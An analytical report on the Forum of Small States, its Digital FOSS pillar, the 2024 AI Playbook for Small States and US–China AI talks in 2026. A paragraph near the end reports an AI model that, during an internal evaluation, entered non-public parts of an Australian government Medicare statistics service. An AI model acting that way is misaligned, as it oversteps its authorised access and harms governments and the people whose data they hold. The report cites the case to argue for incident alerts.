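# The Forum of Small States, the 2024 AI Playbook and Small States' Voice in Frontier AI Negotiations

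## The Forum of Small States and its digital pillar

The Forum of Small States, or FOSS, is an informal group of 108 of the UN's 193 member countries. Singapore has chaired it since it began in New York in 1992. The forum generally defines a small state as a country of about 10 million people or fewer, although some members have grown past that since joining. Members' diplomats meet several times a year to hear briefings, compare views on UN business and seek one another's votes in UN elections. In October 2022 Singapore added a digital pillar, Digital FOSS, and in September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda used it to publish an AI Playbook for Small States.

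By then governments had begun to discuss international rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI regime is a possible set of such rules, on building, testing, reporting on or sharing frontier AI; no binding global one exists. Small states have little of the usual leverage on this subject. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, told PassBlue, an independent news site that covers the UN, that they do not have the big technology companies. He said, with some exaggeration, that those companies are "all in one country" (*Small Countries Are Crucial for the UN's Long-Term Survival*, 2024). Small states do have votes, which were the reason for starting the forum.

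### Lost elections

Chew Tai Soo became Singapore's ambassador to the UN in 1991 and that year watched the elections to the Economic and Social Council, the UN body that coordinates economic and development work. The big countries in each region easily won seats in the first round, and the smaller ones had to compete for the rest. Chew also saw that small states outside an established group were often shut out of the real bargaining, and that missions without a large and energetic staff often did not know what was going on elsewhere at the UN.

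Gafoor, who was there at the start, gave PassBlue much the same explanation. He said smaller countries kept struggling against larger ones for seats on the Security Council and other bodies, but there were enough of them to win if they supported each other. Their numbers matter because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size.

Official accounts differ on who founded the forum. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) wrote that Singapore did, while the ministry's more recent *Small States* names Barbados and Cabo Verde as co-founders. At the twentieth anniversary, K. Shanmugam (2012), then Singapore's foreign minister, said in *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law* that Chew worked with the ambassadors of countries "like" Bahrain, Barbados, Cape Verde, Djibouti, Papua New Guinea and Uruguay. SG101's *The Geopolitical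 Space*, a government explainer for the Singaporean public, says Singapore co-founded a group of 16. These accounts can be reconciled, since they differ over how many countries to call founders. The forum was Chew's initiative, as a later foreign minister, Balakrishnan (2017), put it in *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Singapore*. A few ambassadors helped Chew launch it, and 16 countries were its first members.

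The forum had 105 members by October 2012, when Belarus, Hungary, Liberia and Serbia were the newest, and 107 by 2017. At the forum's thirtieth anniversary, Balakrishnan (2022), in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Opening Remarks*, counted 108 members and pointed out that they were a majority of the General Assembly. That is 11 more than the 97 needed for a majority, and the total has not changed since.

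New York is still the centre, but the ministry also lists chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London, where ambassadors to other international bodies can meet in the same way. The Geneva chapter is fairly new. *Confessions of a small state on human rights* (Foo, 2015), written while Foo Kok Jwee was Singapore's ambassador there, noted that the city had none. Geneva is the most relevant chapter for digital policy because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, is based there.

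### A club with almost no rules

Shanmugam described two founding principles, inclusivity and informality. Inclusivity means that population is the only criterion for joining, with a limit of 10 million, and that members can stay if they outgrow it. Zambia, with nearly 20 million people, is still a member. Because land area and income don't count, Libya qualifies as a small state despite being one of the twenty largest countries in the world, and Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are members alongside Burundi and Haiti.

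The forum has no formal structure, decision-making authority or membership dues. Members agree only to attend meetings as diligently as they can and to join in the discussion. Official descriptions of the forum mention no charter, secretariat, common budget or voting rule, which is consistent with Shanmugam's account of a body that takes no decisions. Singapore's UN mission coordinates the forum, and Singapore pays for the training programmes that carry the forum's name. This arrangement keeps the forum cheap and easy to join, but also makes it unusually dependent on Singapore's diplomats and money.

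Members have no obligation to side with one another, because the forum "does not take common negotiating positions", as Shanmugam put it. This is the most important fact about the forum for any discussion of AI rules. In UN practice, a negotiating group is a set of states that agrees positions in advance and bargains over a text as one party. Most forum members already belong to one. Singapore negotiates with the Group of 77, the large bloc of developing countries, while Denmark, Finland and Sweden are in the European Union. If the forum adopted its own positions, these countries could be committed to two different positions on the same paragraph. Shanmugam argued that members could still use the forum to explain their blocs' positions to each other, and that these discussions helped to build consensus outside it. The head of the UN's Geneva office made a similar point in a speech to members,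 praising them for building "bridges across your differences" (UN Geneva, 2017). Both remarks come from anniversary celebrations, so they are weak evidence that the conversations change any text.

One document has gone out in every member's name, the report of a conference that the forum held in October 2012. Singapore's mission sent it to the UN Secretary-General that month with Neo's (2012) *Letter dated 16 October 2012 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, which submitted it "on behalf of the 105 member States". The report summarises what speakers said and contains no joint demands. Some of the speakers plainly wanted the group to do more. Vladimir Makei, the foreign minister of Belarus, called on small states to unite as a coherent force on an equal footing with large powers. Djibouti's foreign minister, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, wanted members to use the forum more for working out strategies.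 Bhutan's prime minister, Jigmi Thinley, was more cautious and urged joint action where members' interests converged, such as on seats on elected UN bodies. Twelve years later Gafoor still described the forum as "a very informal platform". Members who wanted to submit joint views on a UN text did so through a separate offshoot, the Small States Group, which 55 of them formed in 2023.

### What happens in a meeting

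Singapore typically invites senior UN officials, political leaders, ambassadors and academics to brief members on a current issue, and members question them and exchange views. In June 2020, for instance, Singapore's foreign minister hosted an online session on the 75th anniversary of the UN Charter with Secretary-General António Guterres, the president of the General Assembly and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Gafoor told PassBlue that a Secretary-General has to attend to the permanent members of the Security Council, and that the forum gives smaller countries a chance to raise their concerns with him too.

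A briefing of this kind can replace weeks of work for a mission of three or four diplomats, though it would be a minor convenience for a large foreign ministry. Foo estimated that a single session of the UN Human Rights Council involved around 30 texts and more than 100 side events, which a small delegation could not physically attend. The same few people also had to follow the World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization and the ITU, and some Pacific island states had no office in Geneva at all. When PassBlue asked Gafoor in 2024 what most hindered small states at the UN, he still cited a lack of time and staff. Technical negotiations on AI fall to the same small teams.

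Candidates for UN posts also come to the forum, including some from non-member countries. Ban Ki-moon, a South Korean, addressed it when he ran for Secretary-General in 2006 and again when he sought a second term in 2011. His visits suggest that outsiders take the members' votes seriously.

It is harder to say whether the forum has fixed the problem Chew set out to fix. Shanmugam noted in 2012 that the sitting president of the General Assembly and the ten before him all came from forum members, though he claimed only that the forum had helped small states become more prominent. In 2017 forum members held four of the fifteen Security Council seats. But Foo calculated that small states had made up only about 38 per cent of the Human Rights Council's past and present membership, well below their share of the UN. Foo attributed this to the effort of getting elected and then doing the work. The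 forum gives a small country an audience for its campaign, but the country still needs its own diplomats to run it.

### Digital FOSS

Lew Chuen Hong launched the digital pillar, Digital FOSS, at a reception in Geneva on 24 October 2022. He was then chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy. IMDA has run Digital FOSS since the launch. In *Transcript of Remarks by CE/IMDA Mr Lew Chuen Hong*, Lew (2022) argued that small countries face specific disadvantages. Their small home markets make it hard to scale up new technologies, and they have difficulty reaching the critical mass of investment that research needs. Large datasets, which machine learning depends on, are also harder for them to assemble. They have trouble making themselves heard in debates over digital rules because those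 debates are often highly technical.

Lew gave the new pillar three aims, under the headings enable, include and architect.

"Enable" meant building up members' own abilities through workshops and study visits on problems most of them share: extending broadband and 5G, putting health and education services online, retraining workers, and keeping data flowing across borders without giving up privacy or security. Lew also promised an online platform to connect governments with firms or agencies that might solve their problems.

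To "include" small states meant bringing them into the processes where others were shaping digital rules. Lew had in mind the UN's Summit of the Future, held in September 2024, and the Global Digital Compact, the political agreement on digital cooperation that came out of the summit. Digital FOSS would convene governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva, New York and Vienna, and work with the ITU, the UN Development Programme and the UN's technology envoy.

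To "architect" meant shaping common rules and norms for a digital world that could benefit everyone. Of Lew's three aims, this was the closest to negotiating a frontier AI regime and also the vaguest. Lew conceded that technological competition would continue and argued that countries could still find common ground, but did not suggest how 108 countries with no common positions would draft or defend a rule.

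The highest-level Digital FOSS meeting on public record took place on 30 May 2024, when ministers, ambassadors and senior officials met behind closed doors at the Asia Tech x Singapore summit. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the meeting and afterwards issued a chair's summary, which carries less weight than a communiqué because the chair writes it in her own name and the other governments do not sign it. According to *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum* (Teo, 2024), participants recognised that AI would benefit from a global approach involving governments, companies and academics, and wanted regulations, standards and testing tools that were fit for purpose. They took note of the playbook, then in preparation, and agreed that the Global Digital Compact should address the difficulties small states share.

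That last point is the nearest thing in the summary to a negotiating demand, though it is very general. Teo recorded no agreed wording for the compact and nothing specific to frontier AI, such as who should test the most capable models or on what terms small states should have access to them. The meeting was closed, and the discussion may have gone further than its chair chose to report.

### Training officials

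Most of Digital FOSS's visible work falls under "enable". Gafoor told PassBlue that this comes first because a diplomat from a small island state may know that AI matters but not what to advise their government, let alone what to argue for at the UN.

ITU Academy, the ITU's training arm, lists a course that it runs jointly with IMDA for officials of about director level from forum countries. It takes up to 30 people for five full days of lectures, panel discussions and site visits, and Singapore covers flights, accommodation and meals. Participants should learn to describe the potential and risks of AI for small states, among other things, and must score above 70 per cent in the tests to earn a certificate. A second five-day course, which ITU Academy lists under IMDA's name alone, covers AI governance in a module with online harms, data protection and cybersecurity, after sessions on telecoms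 competition and infrastructure finance. In both courses, AI is one topic in a broad syllabus for regulators. Such a course could help a ministry write a sensible national policy, but it would do little to prepare officials to argue over how to evaluate a frontier model.

Singapore's foreign ministry runs two older schemes alongside these. The FOSS Fellowship, which began in 2015, brings ambassadors from the chapter cities to Singapore on study visits, and had hosted 147 of them from 85 countries by 2025. The other, a technical assistance package called "FOSS for Good", ran from 2022 to 2023 and was open to every member. Its first executive programme was an online course on leadership during the pandemic, with a session on digital transformation. According to South-South Galaxy's *Forum of Small States (FOSS) for Good Technical Assistance Package*, the course drew 27 senior officials from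 21 countries, and two short courses in Singapore that July, one of them on digital health, drew 28 participants from 20 countries. The classes are small, but over several years the two schemes help Singapore get to know many of the people it would deal with in a UN negotiation.

### 2025 and 2026

Little is on record about Digital FOSS since the playbook came out. In September 2025, the most recent event listed on IMDA's page, *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)*, was the May 2024 dialogue. The wider forum has been more active. Singapore renewed "FOSS for Good" for the 2025 and 2026 financial years and has brought the Small States Group into discussions of UN80, the UN's reform programme.

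The clearest sign that the forum is active on AI is a speech Teo gave on 20 February 2026 to close a UN panel on the role of science in international AI governance. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) introduced Singapore as a country of 6 million people and the convener of the forum, and offered "a perspective from a small state". This careful wording presents the view as Singapore's, with the forum as a credential. In May 2026 Singapore's UN mission helped to launch a report on digital development in small island states, but the report was a UN Development Programme project.

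Ambassadors' briefings and closed dialogues produce few public records, so Digital FOSS may well have done more in these two years than is publicly known. It appears to have issued no joint statement on frontier AI rules.

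## What the AI Playbook for Small States recommends and leaves out

The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which IMDA compiled with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, is the nearest thing forum members have to a shared text on AI. Most of its roughly 40 pages give practical advice on training people, finding computing power and data, using AI in public services and managing its everyday risks, with examples from member countries. It contains almost nothing on frontier AI. A diplomat could use it in a negotiation to explain why small countries need help with AI, but would find no advice on what rules to seek for the countries and companies that build the most capable models.

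### From "AI Governance Playbook" to "AI Playbook"

Singapore and Rwanda announced the project in May 2024, at the closed Digital FOSS meeting during the Asia Tech x Singapore summit. Eighteen member states attended, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. The two governments called it an "AI Governance Playbook" and promised it by the end of the year. It would cover the secure design, development, evaluation and implementation of AI systems, and allow for the constraints that small states face. That scope might have brought it close to frontier AI rules, since one of the main things such rules could settle is how developers should evaluate their models. Teo said that by working together small states could become "a credible force in digital governance".

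Consultations with members had already begun at the start of 2024, according to Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states*. CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, reported that Singapore would present an outline to small states during the Digital FOSS Fellowship Programme, a one-week course for senior officials and UN ambassadors. Singapore also asked all members what problems they had with AI and what support they needed, then sorted the replies into themes and matched them with examples of what members had tried.

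It is not clear how many members replied. The news service allAfrica reported at the launch that all 108 had given input, but in the acknowledgements Singapore and Rwanda thank only 24 other countries, along with the ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Most likely, Singapore approached every member and 24 governments sent comments or material. Including Singapore and Rwanda, that makes 26 countries, or about a quarter of the forum. This is a respectable response from a group with so many small ministries, but it doesn't make the playbook the agreed view of 108 governments. The 24 are a varied group that includes Denmark, New Zealand, Switzerland, Lesotho, Suriname and Timor-Leste.

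Teo launched the finished text in New York on 22 September 2024, during the UN's Summit of the Future. Its title no longer included the word "Governance". Neither government appears to have explained the change, and they may have just wanted a shorter name. The new title fits the contents better, because only one of the four chapters is mainly about governance. IMDA's web page on Digital FOSS still uses the old name in its summary of the May meeting.

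### Rwanda's part and what it gained

According to the preface, Rwanda "partnered with Singapore, as convening chair, to compile the initial version". There is no public account of how the two divided the writing, but Singapore collected the replies from members. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in 2023 (Quenum, 2024, *Rwanda, Singapore Launch 'AI Playbook' for Small States*), so it had recent experience of the work that the playbook recommends. Having Rwanda's name on the cover probably also helped because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and poorer members might have doubted that a guide from Singapore alone would apply to them.

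Teo said the partnership grew out of the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, an expert group that Singapore's chief AI officer took part in. Singapore had invited the whole body to meet forum members. At the launch, Teo said this process had given Singapore and "another country that we admire greatly" an opportunity to write the playbook together.

The arrangement gave Rwanda publicity and closer contact with Singapore's agencies and companies. Rwanda shared the credit at a UN summit and had two of its projects included in the playbook, which suited its ministry's stated aim of becoming a global leader in responsible and inclusive AI. Officials from Rwanda's identity, immigration and information technology agencies also travelled to Singapore for the May announcement. The New Times reported that they studied passport-free clearance at Changi Airport and met CrimsonLogic, a Singaporean technology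 company, to discuss building a Rwandan digital ID similar to Singapore's Singpass. These talks were about a possible project and may have had little to do with the playbook.

Nothing suggests that Rwanda gained a larger say over frontier AI, or that it sought one. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, spoke in May 2024 of the "enormous economic opportunities" in AI. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, set out three questions for deciding whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is only a market for it. Both were talking mainly about a share in the industry.

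### Four shared constraints

Singapore and Rwanda grouped the members' difficulties under four headings:

- access to resources and funding
- small domestic markets, which rule out economies of scale
- access to data, whether from inside the country or outside
- a shortage of expertise and AI talent

In its preface, the AI Playbook for Small States lists weak influence under the second heading. It states that a country with a small market cannot have "a significant voice in international AI development", and that the global debate on AI norms may not take enough account of small states' circumstances as a result. The diagnosis is sensible, and it is the closest thing in the preface to a complaint about larger countries.

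Members also told Singapore that they wanted strategies for increasing the use of AI, a way to share governance principles and testing tools, and advice on AI's effects on society. Each chapter of the Playbook addresses these requests through "focal points", short questions followed by a few paragraphs of suggestions. Boxed case studies show what particular countries have done.

The Playbook's 14 national cases come from ten countries, all of them high-income except Rwanda and Mauritius. The list of difficulties came from a broad range of members, but most of the worked examples came from governments with money to spend. According to Singapore's box on retraining, for instance, one national scheme has upskilled 243,000 people, which is more than the entire population of some forum members. A very small island state could borrow the idea but could not run a programme of that size.

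### Chapter 1: people, computing power and data

The first chapter advises governments to work with universities on specialised AI courses, retrain existing technical staff, and teach basic AI skills to everyone else. Estonia's case has the most specific targets. By 2030, the government wants 80 per cent of the population to have elementary AI and data skills, and AI to be in use across the whole public sector and three quarters of the private sector.

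Singapore and Rwanda suggest that a country might build its own data centres for sensitive work, such as national security, and rent cloud services for the rest. They recommend opening suitable government datasets to companies, as Denmark does through a national data portal. They also warn that AI systems need a lot of electricity and cooling water.

The most interesting case is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland's foreign ministry launched in January 2024 with the country's two federal technology institutes (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and partners abroad. Its members pool supercomputing time, data, software and expertise so that researchers who lack them can run projects that serve the UN's development goals. The projects must publish their results and be open about their models and training data. When the playbook came out, ICAIN expected to be fully operational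 by early 2025.

ICAIN is the closest thing in the playbook to benefit-sharing, which means giving states access to AI models, computing power, money or training, often in return for joining an agreement. A small state could cite it as a working example of shared computing. But ICAIN shares resources for research and does not provide access to frontier models. It is also voluntary, and a country does not have to agree to international rules to get access.

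### Chapter 2: clinics, farms and ministries

The second chapter recommends that small states concentrate on a few important industries, since they can't do everything. For small businesses, it suggests "sandboxes", controlled settings where a company can try AI with help from government and larger technology firms before committing to it. It also recommends that ministries run pilot projects in public services and train officials for their specific jobs.

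Rwanda's health service provides the best example. The country has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so nurses in call centres need to work out quickly who requires urgent care. A chatbot gives the nurse questions to ask the patient and uses the answers to help identify critical cases. The nurse stays on the call. To govern the service, the Rwandan branch of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a network linked to the World Economic Forum (WEF), adapted the WEF's 2020 framework for medical chatbots. Borrowing an existing framework is probably the most transferable lesson, since few small ministries could write one from scratch.

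The AI Playbook for Small States gives little evidence that the chatbot works. It says the chatbot makes nurses more productive and shortens response times, but it gives no figures and does not mention an evaluation or cases in which the chatbot misjudged a patient. It offers similarly little evidence that AI has improved crop yields and reduced water use in Mauritius. These are governments' descriptions of their own projects, and the playbook is more useful as a list of ideas than as proof of results.

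In early 2024, Finland's transport and communications ministry tested generative AI to help draft legislation, with the EU's Data Act and related laws as trial material. The project evaluated only Finnish language models, and the playbook presents this as a gain in "strategic autonomy". Few forum members have domestic models they could use instead of foreign ones.

### Chapter 3: trust and testing

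The third chapter, which best fits the project's original title, separates risks inherent in a model, such as made-up answers, bias and toxic language, from those that come from its use, such as misinformation and cyber-attacks. The AI Playbook recommends that governments adopt a broad framework for dealing with both, check whether existing laws on privacy and misinformation already cover AI, and improve the public's digital literacy. New Zealand's privacy commissioner carried out this kind of legal check in 2023, issuing guidance on how the country's Privacy Act applies to AI at each stage from collecting training data to acting on a model's output.

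Singapore supplied the material on testing. Its AI Verify toolkit is for traditional AI, such as systems that classify or predict. It combines technical tests with checks on whether a company follows suitable procedures, for example on transparency and accountability. Project Moonshot is for generative AI and offers benchmarking, which scores a model on standard questions or tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce unwanted output. Both toolkits are open-source, so a company or ministry can use them without paying for a licence and can add its own tests.

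These tools would help a bank or hospital decide whether a chatbot is suitable for its customers. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a new frontier model has a harder task, because it needs access to the model before release, specialists who can look for rare but severe dangers, and the authority to stop the release if they find one. The toolkits use some of the same methods, but the playbook does not discuss who should have this access or authority.

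### Chapter 4: partners abroad

The *AI Playbook for Small States* argues in its last chapter that small states can make up for limited resources by working with each other and with international organisations. Together they can share what they know and gain "overall heft" in debates about global norms. The chapter describes training under Digital FOSS, the ITU's *AI for Good* programme and UNDP projects such as iVerify, a fact-checking tool that Honduras, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia have used.

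Only Slovakia's case is about shaping an international text. Slovakia presided in 2019 when the council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the OECD AI Principles, which the G20 drew on that same year. In 2024 Slovakia chaired the working group that updated the principles, and that summer it became co-chair, with India, of a partnership between the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. According to the Slovak account, the updated principles also informed the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

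Slovakia, a country of about 5 million people, evidently mattered in AI diplomacy. It took the chair and built consensus among governments that already agreed on much, in an organisation that most forum members do not belong to. The principles are non-binding. Slovakia's experience is a useful guide for a small state seeking a procedural role, but it is less useful for judging how a large group of small states might win a concession from a government that had reasons to refuse.

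### Reading it as a negotiating brief

Negotiators working on a frontier AI regime would have to address several subjects that rarely come up when a ministry buys a chatbot. They might set computing thresholds, which would place extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would need verification, meaning ways for countries to check that others are following the rules. They might also consider restraint, such as an agreed pause in development. The table compares these and three other subjects with the playbook's text.

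| Subject | What the playbook contains |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons | Nothing on testing for them; cyber-attacks appear as an example of a risk from use |
| Loss of human control over AI | Nothing direct; "safety and alignment R&D" is one of nine areas in Singapore's framework for generative AI |
| Computing thresholds | Nothing; computing power appears as a resource that countries need and as a burden on the environment |
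| Verification | Nothing; "verify" occurs only in the names of software tools |
| Restraint in development | Nothing |
| Benefit-sharing | No proposal under that name, but voluntary schemes such as ICAIN and open-source toolkits |

The playbook deserves some credit for mentioning alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Singapore's framework also includes incident reporting and third-party testing, which could both be part of a frontier agreement. But the playbook mentions them only in a one-page summary of that domestic framework, and it does not suggest that other countries should seek them in an international one.

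The International Science Council (2026), a global body of scientific organisations, read the text more generously, writing in its account of Singapore's AI policy that the playbook expanded earlier principles to "address the risks of frontier models such as large language models". The playbook does discuss large language models, some of which are frontier models, but the risks it covers also arise with ordinary commercial chatbots. *Issued AI Playbook for Small States*, an entry in the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert, also mislabels the document, classifying it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement" although no government commits itself to anything in it.

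In the playbook's second chapter, Singapore and Rwanda observe that there is now a large variety of proprietary and open-source models to choose from. Much of their advice assumes that this supply will last, and that assumption matters more than any term missing from the playbook. A frontier AI regime could change the supply by delaying the release of the most capable models, restricting open-source versions or limiting which countries could use them. Even a government that cares only about adoption therefore has a stake in the regime's rules, but the playbook does not help it work out what that stake is.

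A negotiator could assemble a reasonable list of requests from the AI Playbook for Small States: shared computing power on terms like ICAIN's, training for officials, and free testing tools that reflect different languages and cultures. The Playbook does not discuss what small states might offer in return, or the terms on which they should refuse to join.

### A guide to adoption

The playbook is a guide to adopting AI, and it would be unfair to fault it for not proposing a treaty. Singapore and Rwanda described it as an initial "seed" for discussion and organised it around what members had asked for. They were also collecting good practice, and few small states had any experience of regulating frontier developers, since hardly any of those companies are based there. The forum also takes no common positions, so it could not easily have published one on pausing AI development.

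This reply explains most of the omissions, but the two governments also had a diplomatic purpose. In the preface they hoped that members would "amplify our collective voice in the international arena". In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at DPGA Third Annual Members Meeting*, Teo (2024) gave the aims as raising members' capabilities together and enabling them to "participate meaningfully in international discussions on AI governance". The playbook partly serves the first aim. An official who followed all its advice would understand AI better and buy it more wisely, but would still need to learn what the arguments over frontier rules were about.

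The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states* offers another explanation. It describes the playbook as one more set of "best practices", consistent with Singapore's pragmatic, pro-business approach to AI. On this reading, Singapore's preference for voluntary guidance influenced the text as much as the members' requests did. Both explanations could be true, and the published record does not show which mattered more.

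Singapore has pursued AI safety outside the playbook. In May 2025, Teo chaired a closed roundtable for 18 countries and international organisations at the annual summit where she had announced the playbook a year earlier. The roundtable was about the science of AI safety, according to *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable on Digital* (Teo, 2025), and did not carry the Digital FOSS name. In her February 2026 speech as convener of the forum, Teo listed Singapore's AI safety institute, its joint testing with other countries and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that experts drew up at a conference in Singapore. She did not mention the playbook. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, listed the playbook and the Singapore Consensus as separate contributions.

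This division of labour makes practical sense because joint testing requires laboratories and specialists that most forum members lack. One drawback is that work on frontier safety and work with small states have been largely separate, even though the same ministry in Singapore is involved in both.

### Updates and use since 2024

Singapore and Rwanda called the playbook a "living document" that they would update periodically, and invited members to keep sending contributions. No second edition appears to have come out by December 2026. The copy on IMDA's website is still dated 22 September 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline has no later entry.

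Singapore has continued to distribute the first edition. In September 2025 its digital ministry opened the Singapore Digital Gateway, a website with more than 30 resources for policymakers in other countries. MDDI's *Singapore Launches Digital Platform to Share Resources with Countries for Inclusive Development* (2025) lists the playbook among them, along with AI Verify and Project Moonshot. Two weeks later Yong (2025), in *Statement by Ms Charine Yong, Delegate to the 80th Session*, told a UN committee that Singapore and Rwanda had launched the playbook "last year" and that Singapore was now developing the gateway. She did not mention a revision of the playbook, but she did refer to version 2.0 of a different guide, on digital inclusion, which Singapore had produced with UNDP using examples from more than thirty countries. Singapore can evidently revise its guides, so the AI playbook may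 have become a lower priority.

The playbook would be worth updating even if its scope stayed the same. Many of its cases describe plans and pilots from 2024, and a reader in 2026 would want to know whether ICAIN opened on schedule or whether Finland has kept using AI to draft laws.

No government seems to have publicly reported using the playbook to write a strategy, change a law or prepare for a negotiation. This is weak evidence of failure, since officials often borrow from a guide without citing it, and the influence of a short document of general advice is hard to trace. Its ideas still appear in Singapore's own diplomacy. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Teo presented three lessons from Singapore's experience: put infrastructure, data and skills in place; build trust; and use AI for the public good (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention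 at the Global Dialogue*). These closely match the themes of the playbook's first three chapters, although Teo did not mention it. She added that "so much is still unknown about AI risks" and referred to the Singapore Consensus on that point.

Some contributors to the playbook have since found more direct help elsewhere. Trinidad and Tobago, one of the 24 countries in the acknowledgements, is developing a national AI framework, and UNDP has described working with the country on trust and safety. In July 2026, UNDP also published *Small States, Big Signals*, which draws on workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories. It covers some of the same topics as the playbook, with newer evidence on how small states are using AI. Like the playbook, it does not propose a single regulatory model.

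## Where frontier AI rules are being negotiated in 2026

As of December 2026, no group of governments appears to be negotiating a comprehensive treaty on frontier AI. The closest thing is a dialogue that the United States and China began in September, in which they have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Small states are not part of it. They may be able to join Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China has proposed. Neither is known to be drafting limits on how companies build or test their most capable models. Every UN member can speak in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it does not write binding rules.

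### From Beijing to New York

The US–China talks originated in Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together so that AI would serve the common welfare of the international community, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Other countries would presumably benefit, but only the two governments would take part in the dialogue.

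The first session took place during trade talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the main topic was a trade truce about to expire, and that AI and critical minerals were also on the agenda. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during this round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

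The officials publicly known to have taken part are therefore responsible for finance and trade. AI specialists may have attended too, since neither government seems to have published a full list of participants. The forum's members know each other through their UN missions, which usually deal with foreign ministries, so a small-state coalition would have to find a way to reach treasury and trade officials. Those officials also negotiate on other issues, so either side could, in principle, make concessions on AI in return for tariff cuts or rare-earth magnets.

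Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. This explanation flatters Beijing and has little independent support.

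### The September agreement

The US and China published their agreement in separate statements on 25 and 26 September. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), first published in the International Business Times, quotes both versions of the agreement, each only two or three sentences long.

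The United States and China use different terms for the subject of their agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the new body the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use this term for AI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general. China's announcement, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could become a dispute about scope, because an "SI incident" might mean one that involves a frontier model, while an "AI incident" could involve a hospital chatbot or a delivery robot.

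The incident channel is the two countries' most concrete agreement, but most of its operating details are still undefined. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not set a threshold or explain who would staff the channel and what a government should do after receiving an alert.

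Commentators have compared the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche drew on those crisis contacts to argue that the channel lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond. Without these, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, a prompt call could prevent a crisis only if the officials receiving it understood it and had some reason to believe it.

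Third countries would also have no right under the September statements to a warning about an AI incident that affects them. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company said it had no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. The statements would not entitle Australia to a warning about such an incident, and a small state with few cybersecurity staff might need one even more. Asking the United States and China to extend their alerts to any affected country would be a modest request, and it would not require either of them to limit its own AI development.

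The Associated Press reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in the new working-level contacts (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). That assessment seems fair, because governments that distrust each other can more easily begin by talking about accidents than by inspecting each other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told reporters that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

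### The November talks and Shenzhen

Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech, added that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's public summary of the dialogue did not include the specific subjects Bessent listed.

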